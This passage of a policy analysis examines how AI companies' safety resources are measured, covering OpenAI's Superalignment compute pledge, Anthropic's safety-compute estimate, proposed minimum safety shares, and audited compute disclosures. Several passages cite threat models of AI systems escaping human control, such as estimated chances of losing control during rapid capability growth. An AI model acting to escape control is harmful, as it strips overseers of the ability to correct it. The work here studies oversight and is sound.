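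The department's guidance has no fixed formula, and prosecutors usually apply it after something has gone wrong. They can then compel a company to hand over emails and budgets, which gives them a much clearer view than a regulator gets from a description the company writes for it. The guidance can prevent harm only if companies fund compliance properly because they expect prosecutors to ask about it later.

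### What financial auditors' hours reveal

Financial auditing is closer to external AI evaluation. An outside firm examines a company's accounts by a deadline, using records and access the company provides. Investors see the auditor's opinion but usually not how much work went into it.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US, spent years trying to change this. In 2015 it consulted on 28 possible "audit quality indicators". In November 2024 it adopted a rule that would have made larger audit firms publish eight kinds of figures. The table shows those most directly about resources, with possible equivalents for AI evaluation.

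| Audit figure | Possible equivalent for AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Share of hours worked by partners and managers | Share of hours worked by senior evaluators |
| Average weekly workload of partners and managers | Weekly hours of evaluators in the month before a release |
| Training and experience of staff | Years spent on evaluations and in the relevant subject |
| Experience in the client's industry | Experience with the risk under test |
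| Staff retention | Share of the evaluation team still there a year later |
| Share of hours before and after the client's year end | Share of hours before and after the final model version arrived |

The rule never took effect, because the PCAOB withdrew it in February 2025 before the Securities and Exchange Commission had decided whether to approve it. Audit firms had objected that the numbers would mislead readers who lacked context and that smaller firms would struggle with the cost. AI developers could make the same arguments against publishing evaluators' hours.

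Research gives some support to the idea behind the rule. *Audit effort and earnings management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008) studied 9,738 audits in Greece between 1994 and 2002. It examined accounting entries that change reported profit without a matching movement of cash, beyond what a company's circumstances would explain. When auditors worked fewer hours, these entries were more likely to raise profits, and the increases were larger. Companies were also more likely to report profits just large enough to avoid a loss.

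This doesn't prove that extra hours would have stopped the exaggeration, since a company that plans to inflate its profits may choose an auditor who won't look hard. But auditors also tend to spend longer on clients they distrust, which would make longer audits go with worse accounts. Caramanis and Lennox found that longer audits went with better accounts, so the benefit of extra hours could be larger than it appears.

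Auditors' workload matters as well as total hours. *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality* (Lopez and Peters, 2012) found signs of lower quality when an auditor's clients had year ends close together. A survey of more than 700 auditors (Persellin and colleagues, 2019) found that they worked on average five hours a week beyond the point at which they thought quality began to suffer, and often 20 hours beyond it at the busiest time of year. The survey figures rely on the auditors' own opinions, and people who feel overworked may exaggerate the effect on their work.

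AI evaluators face similar peaks when several developers release models in the same month. An annual average of hours or staff would hide these peaks, so it is better to measure the weeks before each release. The audit research can't show how many hours an AI evaluation needs, though. Researchers can compare thousands of roughly similar audits because audits happen every year and follow detailed common standards, but AI evaluation doesn't yet have such standards or that many similar cases.

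### How outside raters score AI companies

Outside raters have no legal powers, so they have to work from what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades leading companies in its AI Safety Index. One indicator in the index records what each company reported about elicitation for one of its main models, using Appendix 3.2 of the EU code as the standard.

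| Company and model | Effort reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits and automatic summaries in cyber tests; five attempts in a virology test; tools and versions without safeguards in tests of biological and other weapons risks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts in cyber tests; a version without safeguards, but not which tests used it |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of 2 hours in machine learning research tests |
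| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned |

The clearest result is the gap between the first three companies and the other five. This is a gap in disclosure, since a company may have elicited its model's capabilities carefully and published nothing. It also does not show that the five broke the EU's rules. Meta and xAI have until August 2027 to comply for the models assessed, Llama 4 and Grok-4, because both came out before August 2025.

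For the three companies that reported something, the indicator shows which methods they used but not whether they used them enough. Twelve attempts could mean 12 runs of 100,000 tokens or 12 runs of 50 million. Google DeepMind's figures are the most useful because they give both the number and the length of runs. The 43 short runs and the 16 long runs each total about 32 hours, so a reader could compare their results to see whether the model did better with fewer, longer attempts. None of the entries shows whether performance was still rising when the runs stopped.

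The safety research group SaferAI rates companies' written policies instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

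Besides the criterion on matching attackers' elicitation, several others bear on whether safety staff have the authority and support to do their work.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| An executive in charge of risk | Median of 0%; Anthropic 75%; G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% |
| A role for internal auditors | Seven of the 12 companies at 0% |
| A defined level of acceptable risk | All companies below 25% |
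| Risk governance as a whole | Median of 20%; highest possible by combining the companies' best practices, 75% |

The third of these matters for testing budgets because, if a company hasn't defined how much risk it will accept, nobody can calculate how many clean runs are needed to show that a model is below that level. The gap in the last row suggests that many companies could improve their governance by copying what others already do, without waiting for new research.

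SaferAI scores companies on what their written policies contain, and its report acknowledges that companies may not follow them in practice. A company with a well-written policy and three overworked evaluators could outscore one with a vague policy and a large, well-equipped team. Scoring also involves judgement, but SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can check them.

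These policies are starting to have legal force in the US. According to the SaferAI report, California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework. The law does not set a minimum budget for evaluations, and it is unclear what would count as a violation. But a company that promises evaluators 20 working days takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by promising "sufficient time". This gives the company's lawyers a reason to oppose the specific promises that some raters reward.

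Neither rating can show how many people worked on an evaluation, how many tokens they could use, which requests managers refused or how many results nobody had time to check. Staff surveys and interviews could reveal some of this, though a company can decline to take part. To verify the rest, someone would have to compare the company's claims with its payroll, computing logs and test records. The AI Office could ask for these records, as could an auditor whose contract guaranteed access.

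## How much of their resources do AI companies give to safety work?

A company's safety share is the fraction of its compute, money or staff that goes to safety work. The figure means little unless the company also states the total it is a fraction of and the period it covers. OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research left both unclear, and the company and its critics still disagree about whether it kept the promise.

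### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's task was to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

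Less than a year later both leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune it had never received anything close to 20%, according to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more mid-quarter for new projects. The sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

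According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team got only about 1% to 2%, and on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said that it was upholding the commitment and had always meant it for safety work across the company, not for one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the compute for "superintelligence alignment", and it described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate work already under way. The letter referred more broadly to "AI safety". If OpenAI counts the testing of its current products, it could meet the commitment as the letter describes it without doing what it announced in 2023.

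### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. Both fit the wording. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. If the company reserves a fifth of those chips for four years, safety researchers get 20 units a year, or 80 in total. But if "the compute we've secured" means a single pool of 100 units, they get 20 units over four years, or 5 a year.

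The source also mentioned a third possibility, in which the team would get 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On that reading, a team with 1% to 2% in its first year was on schedule, and nobody could prove a breach before July 2027. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher about as able as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of compute, so the team might have needed most of its compute late. That could justify waiting, but it doesn't explain why managers refused compute for projects the team already wanted to run.

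The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's total has grown quickly since. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier, so its compute grew faster than the world's. The table assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI's total doubles every year.

| Year of the pledge | Total compute (units) | Safety share at 20 units a year | Safety share at 5 units a year |
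|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Third | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| All four | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% |

Under the third reading, safety research would get 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last, and those 17 units would still be only about 2% of that year's compute. If OpenAI had instead promised 20% of the compute it had each year, safety research would have received 300 units over the period, almost four times as much as under the generous reading of the actual pledge and 15 times as much as under the strict one.

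### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems used about 12% in the same week. The two figures may overlap, because AI agents can do safety research.

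This estimate has a clearer denominator than OpenAI's pledge, but it leaves out the compute used to serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses Anthropic's securities filing to estimate that paying customers accounted for no more than 27% to 38% of the company's compute spending. If customers took that much and research took the rest, safety work would have used about 4% of Anthropic's total compute.

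A single week may not represent the whole year, because safety testing may bunch up before a release and a large training run can use most of the compute in the weeks before that. Suppose safety work takes 4% of research compute for 40 weeks of the year and 15% in the 12 weeks before major releases. The yearly average is 6.5%, but any single week would show either 4% or 15%. A company could also pick a flattering week after the fact. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, but a year of weekly figures would remove the doubt.

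The result also depends on what the company counts as safety work. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, so someone has to decide whether to count the method as safety work.

Anthropic reports compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. An auditor can count chips and inspect the records of what ran on them, which is easier than checking how much of a manager's attention went to safety. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor figures like this one. They could check both the total and how the company classified its work.

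A small share of a very large budget can still be a lot of money. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026. If safety work had received 6% of that, it would have had about $580 million. The real amount could be much higher or lower, because research spending includes salaries as well as compute, and safety work may need more people per chip than other research.

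### Estimates from outside

Outsiders can estimate how much compute a company uses for research without the company's help. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI each use for research and development and for inference (running finished models). To calculate the share of research compute that goes to safety, outsiders would also need to know which research jobs were about safety, and that information is in the company's own records.

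Published research is easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares the share of each lab's published research that concerns safety, and finds a steady fall at Anthropic. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that capabilities researchers have started to publish more. For example, a company that publishes 30 safety papers and 10 others in one year has a safety share of 75%. If it publishes another 30 safety papers and 70 others the next year, the share drops to 30%, even though its safety researchers have done just as much. Counting publications also leaves out work that a company keeps secret, including some of the most sensitive tests of dangerous capabilities.

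Staff counts have a similar weakness, because they depend on how a company organises its teams. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that, after the resignations in 2024, OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. A count of dedicated safety staff would have fallen by about 25 even if they had all carried on with the same work. It would also have missed the change if they had all moved to product research but kept their old job titles.

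### Proposed minimum shares

Several groups have proposed minimum shares, most of them far above Anthropic's 6%. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Because that category includes ethical use, a company could meet the target and still have a much smaller safety share by Anthropic's definition.

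*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes one option that would require companies to give, for example, at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to transparent safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including the development of more capable models, so the purpose is to slow capability research as much as to fund safety.

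*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the same group, proposes that companies first disclose how they use their compute. A company would log every job on its chips, convert usage on different chips to a common unit, and sort research jobs by whether they advance capabilities. An independent auditor would then check the result. Larsen and Dean count a job as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to pass off ordinary research as safety work, but a company gets no credit for safety research that also improves capabilities.

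The proposal includes an example of an invented company before and after it moves compute away from capability research. The rounded figures don't quite add up to 100%.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

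Before the change, other research takes 4 of the 68 points that go to research, or about 6%, the same as Anthropic's estimate. Afterwards it takes 11 of 30, or 37%, which would satisfy a minimum of one third if the whole category counted as safety. The compute for that research does not quite triple, and most of the rise in its share comes from the cut to capability research.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve their successors, by about a year. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

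A fourth proposal ties the minimum to what models can do. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) asks companies to commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from ptd's finding that safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of the construction costs of nuclear power stations.

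The post arrives at 205 by comparing possible damage. It puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion and that of the most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. It assumes that the danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. An increase from 169 to 205 is 7.2 doublings, which multiplies the danger by about 150. An attack that costs $3 billion to $6 billion today would then correspond to one costing roughly $440 billion to $880 billion, about the scale of Chernobyl.

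ptd calls the doubling rule heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the nuclear comparison is also weak. Engineers know fairly well what a containment building has to withstand, so its cost reflects a design that should work. Nobody has a comparable design for controlling very capable AI, so 25% could be far too little or more than safety researchers can use. The trigger is a better idea, because a minimum tied to capability would start to apply as the danger rose, whereas OpenAI's pledge shrank relative to its total compute as the company grew. Companies would also have time to prepare for the minimum. But ptd's trigger comes late. The post cites a forecast that AI will surpass top human experts at about 210, only 5 points higher.

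### Where extra safety compute could come from

None of these minimums specifies where the compute should come from. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking it from serving customers with taking it from developing more capable models. In Gan's model, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. At full speed, getting from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of losing control of AI along the way. A regulator in the model tries to reduce that risk while limiting how much service customers lose and how long progress is delayed.

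Safety research builds up knowledge, which lowers the risk in every later month. The speed at which it builds up depends on the safety share *s*:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ √(*s* / 5%)

The first half represents what the company learns without any dedicated compute, for instance by studying models already in use. The second half grows with the square root of the share, so each extra percentage point adds less than the one before.

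| Safety share of all compute | Speed of learning, relative to a 5% share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.21 |
| 15% | 1.37 |
| 25% | 1.62 |
| 33% | 1.78 |

If the extra compute comes from the share used to serve customers, more capable models still arrive on the same dates. In Gan's main case, customers lose 11.5% of the value they get from the service during the 18 months. Because that value is also proportional to the square root of compute, customers keep a share of 45% × (1 − 0.115)², or 35.2%. The other 9.8 percentage points go to safety research, raising its share to 14.8%. If the company uses more of that compute early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial chance is lower.

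Taking compute from capability research also reduces risk by slowing progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. In Gan's main case, a percentage point of compute from this source reduces risk by 25% more than a point from customers. But it also postpones the day when capability research ends and its compute becomes available for other uses. If customers could then use all of it, their share would jump from 45% to 95%, and they would lose so much from a delay that it is better to take the compute for safety from them. If chips built for training models can't serve customers well, customers lose little from a delay, and capability research should contribute too. The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5% of the compute after capability research ends.

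Anthropic's filing has evidence for both cases. It describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", but also warns that the company could be left with infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs. The share of compute spending that goes to serving customers may decide the matter. In Gan's model, the answer changes once capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, because slightly slowing a very large research effort causes little delay. Gan calculates from the filing that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic would lose less time by taking compute from capability research. But if customers accounted for as much as 38%, only 62% would remain, just below that threshold, and not all of it is capability research.

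Gan's results depend heavily on assumptions, many of which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The 75% is a judgement, and so is the assumption that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. Gan uses the 40% to set how productive safety research is, so the finding that safety compute greatly reduces risk partly follows from that assumption. The model also has only one company, and a regulator who can see and control how that company uses its compute. In the main version, the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts.

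An even more important assumption for anyone setting a minimum is that learning depends on the share of compute that safety research receives, not the amount. In the model, the company's total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share provides eight times as much compute after 18 months, yet researchers learn no faster. That could be right if more capable AI models need proportionately larger safety experiments. But if learning depends on the amount, a company could let its safety share fall for years while its researchers learned faster and faster.

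The model also helps assess whether OpenAI could have reasonably saved most of its pledged compute for the fourth year. Gan finds that safety compute taken from customers should be used early relative to customers' own use, because knowledge gained early protects more of the period that follows, unless safety research becomes productive very quickly. An automated researcher like the one OpenAI hoped to build might have that effect, so the case for waiting depended on whether it would be ready in time.

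### Does a larger share mean the work has enough?

Safety research needs people and ideas as well as compute, and whichever is scarcest limits how much research gets done. If 25 researchers can each design and interpret four experiments a month, and each experiment uses one unit of compute, they can make good use of 100 units a month. With only 40, they would have too little compute, and with 400 they would leave 300 idle or run experiments that nobody has time to study.

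The share of a company's compute that goes to safety work doesn't show whether the safety team has enough. A team that gets 40 units but needs more is equally short whether the company has 200 units, making its share 20%, or 4,000, making it 1%. A low share may also be enough if the work needs little compute. Researchers who read transcripts or study the internal workings of a finished model usually need far less than those who train a new one. But if AI agents design and analyse experiments themselves, a small team directing hundreds of them could use far more compute than its size suggests.

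A high share can also hide waste. A company with a compute quota might give safety researchers its slowest chips, rerun old tests to use up the allowance, or count spam filtering as safety work. The industry objection to fixed engineering hours in the EU's code of practice also applies to compute quotas.

It is more useful to find out what a safety team would do with more resources. A company could double one team's compute for three months and see whether the team finished more studies, found problems it had missed or changed any conclusions. It could do the same with staff, though hiring takes longer. If neither made a difference, the team may lack good ideas, and more compute or staff would not help much. The result would apply only to that team and period, because a new model can create new work.

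Without such a trial, refused requests are the next best evidence. They make the Superalignment case more convincing than the figure of 1% to 2% does alone. Managers turned down compute for projects the team wanted to run, and Leike wrote after resigning that it had become "harder and harder" to get the research done. Together these accounts suggest that a lack of compute held the team back, though most teams would like more compute than they get, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of the refusals. For Anthropic, the 6% figure doesn't show whether the company's safety researchers had all the compute they could use in July.

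## Why are resource levels hard to compare across organisations?

Two companies could use their compute in the same way and truthfully report different safety shares, one 4% and the other 11%. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an invented company that uses 19% of its compute to serve customers, 4% for safeguard classifiers (software that checks for misuse), 64% for capability research and 4% for other research, including safety, and leaves 7% idle.

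| What counts as safety work | What it is a share of | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4 / 100 | 4% |
| Other research | All research | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | All research and classifiers | 8 / 72 | 11.1% |

There is a fair case for counting the classifiers as safety compute, since they help stop people misusing the model, but they are also part of serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, the classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as the customers do, both before and after the company moves compute out of capability research. A company that counts them could therefore raise its safety share just by selling more.

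Larsen and Dean also label 2% of compute as customer use that feeds back into training. Although they define this 2% as part of customer use, it seems to be separate from the 19%, because the other categories add up to 98%. Counting it as research lowers the 5.9% share only slightly, to 5.7%. The overlap would matter more at a company that trained heavily on its customers' conversations.

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% have different denominators too, so the gap between them doesn't show which company did more safety work.

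### Work that improves both safety and capability

How a company classifies its research can affect the safety share more than the choice of denominator does. Suppose 10 of the 64 points of capability research go to training methods that make the model follow instructions more reliably. If the company counts these methods as safety work, the safety share of its research rises from 6% to 21%, even though the research itself hasn't changed.

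Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard way to draw this line. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development, in this case by limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models. Westover and Sheffield want a definition under which such a limit would slow progress substantially, even if companies renamed or rearranged their work to avoid it. They also want experts to mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even when those experts disagree about how useful it is.

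Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all these aims. Westover and Sheffield still prefer to exclude some work, so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety. They also want outsiders to keep access to models, because access spreads both power and information about what the models can do. If capability work proves too hard to separate from other work, they suggest dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

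They count doubtful cases as capability work because they think wrongly limiting a harmless project is much better than exempting one that speeds up AI progress. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible.

Both rules make sense for slowing AI, but they make what is left over a poor measure of safety effort. A method that makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor would probably count as capability work if it also made the model better at mathematics. Staff who read transcripts use very little compute, so their work adds almost nothing to the measure, even if they find a very serious problem. If a company also excludes product development, what remains is best treated as a rough lower bound on its safety research.

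### Chips, prices and people

A company that counts chips without allowing for their speed can misjudge the share of its compute that goes to safety. Suppose safety researchers have 1,000 old chips and everyone else has 1,000 new ones. Safety researchers have 50% of the chips, but if each new chip does three times as much work per hour, they have only 25% of the compute. On another kind of task, the new chips might be five times as fast, and the share would be 17%. No single conversion is right for every task, so a company has to publish the one it used.

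Spending figures have a similar problem, because a developer can run its own model at cost while an outside tester may have to pay the list price. Suppose the same test runs cost the outsider $3,550 and the developer $710. Someone comparing only their spending would conclude that the outsider had tested five times as much. But $710 may understate what the developer gave up. If it was short of chips, it could have sold the same computing time to customers for $3,550. Tokens are a better unit than dollars for comparing how much testing each did, as long as both tested the same model and counted tokens the same way.

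Shared staff and equipment are hard to divide between safety and other work. Suppose 20 engineers maintain the software that runs both training experiments and evaluations, and evaluations make up 10% of the runs. The company could count two engineers as safety staff, in proportion to the runs. It could also count none, because it would need the whole team even without the evaluations, or all 20, because the evaluations couldn't run without them. Each choice can be defended, but a reader who sees only the total number of safety staff can't tell which rule the company used.

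Automation makes staff numbers even less reliable. If a company's team of ten reads 500 transcripts a week, and a new tool lets six people check 3,000 just as carefully, safety staffing has fallen by 40% while the amount of checking has risen sixfold. A rival that still employs ten people to read 500 would look better staffed. The company's compute figures would rise as its staff numbers fell, because the tool needs compute that manual reading didn't.

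### A public institute, an independent evaluator and a company

Public institutes look easy to compare because they have official budgets. The UK figures below come from a research spending plan published by DSIT (2025), the government department that contains AISI. The US figures for CAISI come from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

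| Institute and financial year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | Planned |
| AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Planned, before a later increase |
| CAISI, 2026 | $10 million to $11 million | Roll Call gives up to $10 million, NIST $11 million |
| CAISI, 2027 | $28 million | Requested by the administration |
| CAISI, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Proposed in a House bill |

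Several of these numbers are provisional. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may differ from its final spending. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI without saying how many years the money would cover. That would be £40 million a year over three years, but £12 million a year over ten.

In the US, the House bill would authorise spending, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December.

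At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, AISI's planned £60 million is about $78 million, or seven times CAISI's $11 million, but that doesn't mean AISI can do seven times as much testing. On its website, AISI describes a much broader programme, which includes research on alignment and on how society can adapt to AI, and more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. CAISI belongs to NIST, whose laboratory programmes received $843.9 million in 2026. If other NIST staff help CAISI with measurement or security, their salaries may not appear in CAISI's budget.

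The 2027 budget request would give CAISI an extra $17 million while cutting NIST's laboratory funding by almost $115 million. CAISI could end up with more money of its own but fewer NIST colleagues to call on.

AISI also has resources outside its budget. Its website lists early access to leading models and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Those facilities are worth about 23 times AISI's annual budget, but other researchers use them too, so it makes no sense to add their full value to that budget. Leaving them out understates what AISI can do, so the useful figure would be the number of chip-hours AISI used.

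Dividing a budget by output doesn't solve the problem either. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025/26, AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Dividing £66 million by 30 gives £2.2 million per model, but the 30 models appear to be a running total rather than one year's work, and the £66 million also pays for the grants and research.

An independent evaluator's accounts can be even less informative, because some of its most important resources come from the developers it tests. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI supplied early versions of the model and answered METR's questions. METR could not have bought either elsewhere, and its spending would not properly reflect them. A developer can also withdraw this help before the next evaluation, so the evaluator can depend on it less than on money it already has.

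Donated access is difficult to value even when the donors put a price on it. The Treasury's October package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models. If those credits are valued at list price and the models cost a fifth of that to run, the companies are giving up at most about £40 million. That is a better measure of their contribution than the £200 million, but the laboratory's capacity is better judged by the full value of its funding and credits, which is up to £300 million.

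A rough calculation from Anthropic's 6% gave about $580 million for safety work in half a year, far more than AISI's annual budget. But much of a company's safety research may involve training models, which is expensive, while AISI mostly tests models that others have paid to train. Comparing their safety shares would be meaningless, because AISI exists to do safety and security work and its share is close to 100% whether or not it has enough money to do that work well.

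### How verified compute disclosures would work

Companies could at least make their compute figures comparable. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and have independent auditors check the reports. Larsen and Dean describe how this could work.

A company would start by logging every job on its chips, from training runs that take tens of thousands of chip-hours to customer conversations that take less than one. For a research job, the log would include the owner, code and data. For customer use, it would include the account, model, number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. If an AI agent starts a job, the log would link the job to the agent, so that an auditor could trace a training run back to the coding assistant that launched it. The log would also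 include transcripts, except where the company has promised not to keep the text. In those cases, the auditor would know how much a customer used the model but not what for.

The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would separately estimate its idle compute, including spare chips, broken equipment and new equipment that isn't yet in use.

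Next, the company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would explain the method and give the chip conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects the company had classified as something other than capability work. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be sampled.

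Suppose the auditor investigates all 30 and finds no disguised capability research. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of the compute in that category could still be misclassified. In Larsen and Dean's example, other research uses 4% of the company's total compute, so 10% of it is only 0.4% of the total, and even a small sample is a useful check. But this check would miss safety work wrongly classified as capability research, and capability research recorded as customer use.

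Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. Lifland divides this into checking that the company accurately describes the compute the auditor can see, and checking that there is no other compute. The logs help only with the first check, because a company that rents chips through a partner could be honest about every job in its log and still leave out a large part of its research. To look for hidden compute, an auditor might compare the logs with chip purchases, electricity use and contracts with cloud providers.

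Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these reports through a channel that punishes false statements, such as the safety frameworks required in California and, later, financial filings. They expect many chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to avoid signing something untrue. But executives could still lie, and staff could hide work from them.

### An error as large as the safety share

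Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version of their scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on capability research would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

Whether 6% is small depends on what the auditor is trying to measure. The figure could mean 6% of all the company's compute.

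| Reported figure | Share of all compute | Possible true share with a 6-point error |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research before the slowdown | 64% | 58% to 70% |
| Capability research after the slowdown | 19% | 13% to 25% |
| Other research before the slowdown | 4% | 0% to 10% |
| Other research after the slowdown | 11% | 5% to 17% |

An auditor could easily confirm that capability research had fallen from 64% to 19%, but not whether the company did any safety research before the change, because the possible error is larger than safety research's entire share. For the same reason, the auditor could not reliably distinguish a company at 4% from one at 8%.

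If the error is instead 6% of research compute, it is about 4 points in the "before" case, still as large as the other research. The safety figure would be precise, at 3.8% to 4.2%, only if the error were 6% of each category. That seems unlikely for a company trying to deceive its auditor, since counting a modest part of a very large capability programme as safety is enough to double a small safety category.

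Verified disclosures are therefore much better for enforcing a limit on capability research than for ranking companies by their safety shares. They could also help enforce a high minimum for safety. With a 6-point error, a company that reports a 33% safety share has a true share of at least 27%, well above that of a company that reports 6%. At today's low shares, an auditor comparing safety research would probably learn more by examining the relevant projects one by one than by making the whole ledger slightly more accurate.

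A company that has made no promise about its safety share has less reason to cheat, so its errors may be smaller, and some may overstate the share while others understate it.

### How a target invites relabelling

Suppose the company in the example has to devote 25% of its research compute to safety. It currently devotes 4 of 68 points, or 6%, and would need 17. It could move 13 points of compute to new safety projects, or it could relabel 13 points of existing work as safety work, such as training models to follow instructions and testing them before release.

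The company could also raise its safety share by shrinking the denominator. If it moved 40 points of capability research to a partner whose computers were outside the reporting rules, its own research would fall to 28 points. Its safety share would rise from 6% to 14%, even though the amount of each kind of research hadn't changed.

Larsen and Dean consider outside compute and the misclassification of capability work especially worrying because neither requires an outright lie. A manager who needs to meet a target can sincerely come to see a borderline project as safety research. Larsen and Dean recommend that companies explicitly state in their reports that they are not using these two loopholes. A company that used one anyway would then be making a false claim, though it could still argue otherwise if the definition were vague enough.

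If a definition is so strict that any benefit to capabilities makes a project count against a limit, a company may instead drop safety research that has such a benefit, even when it is the most useful research available.

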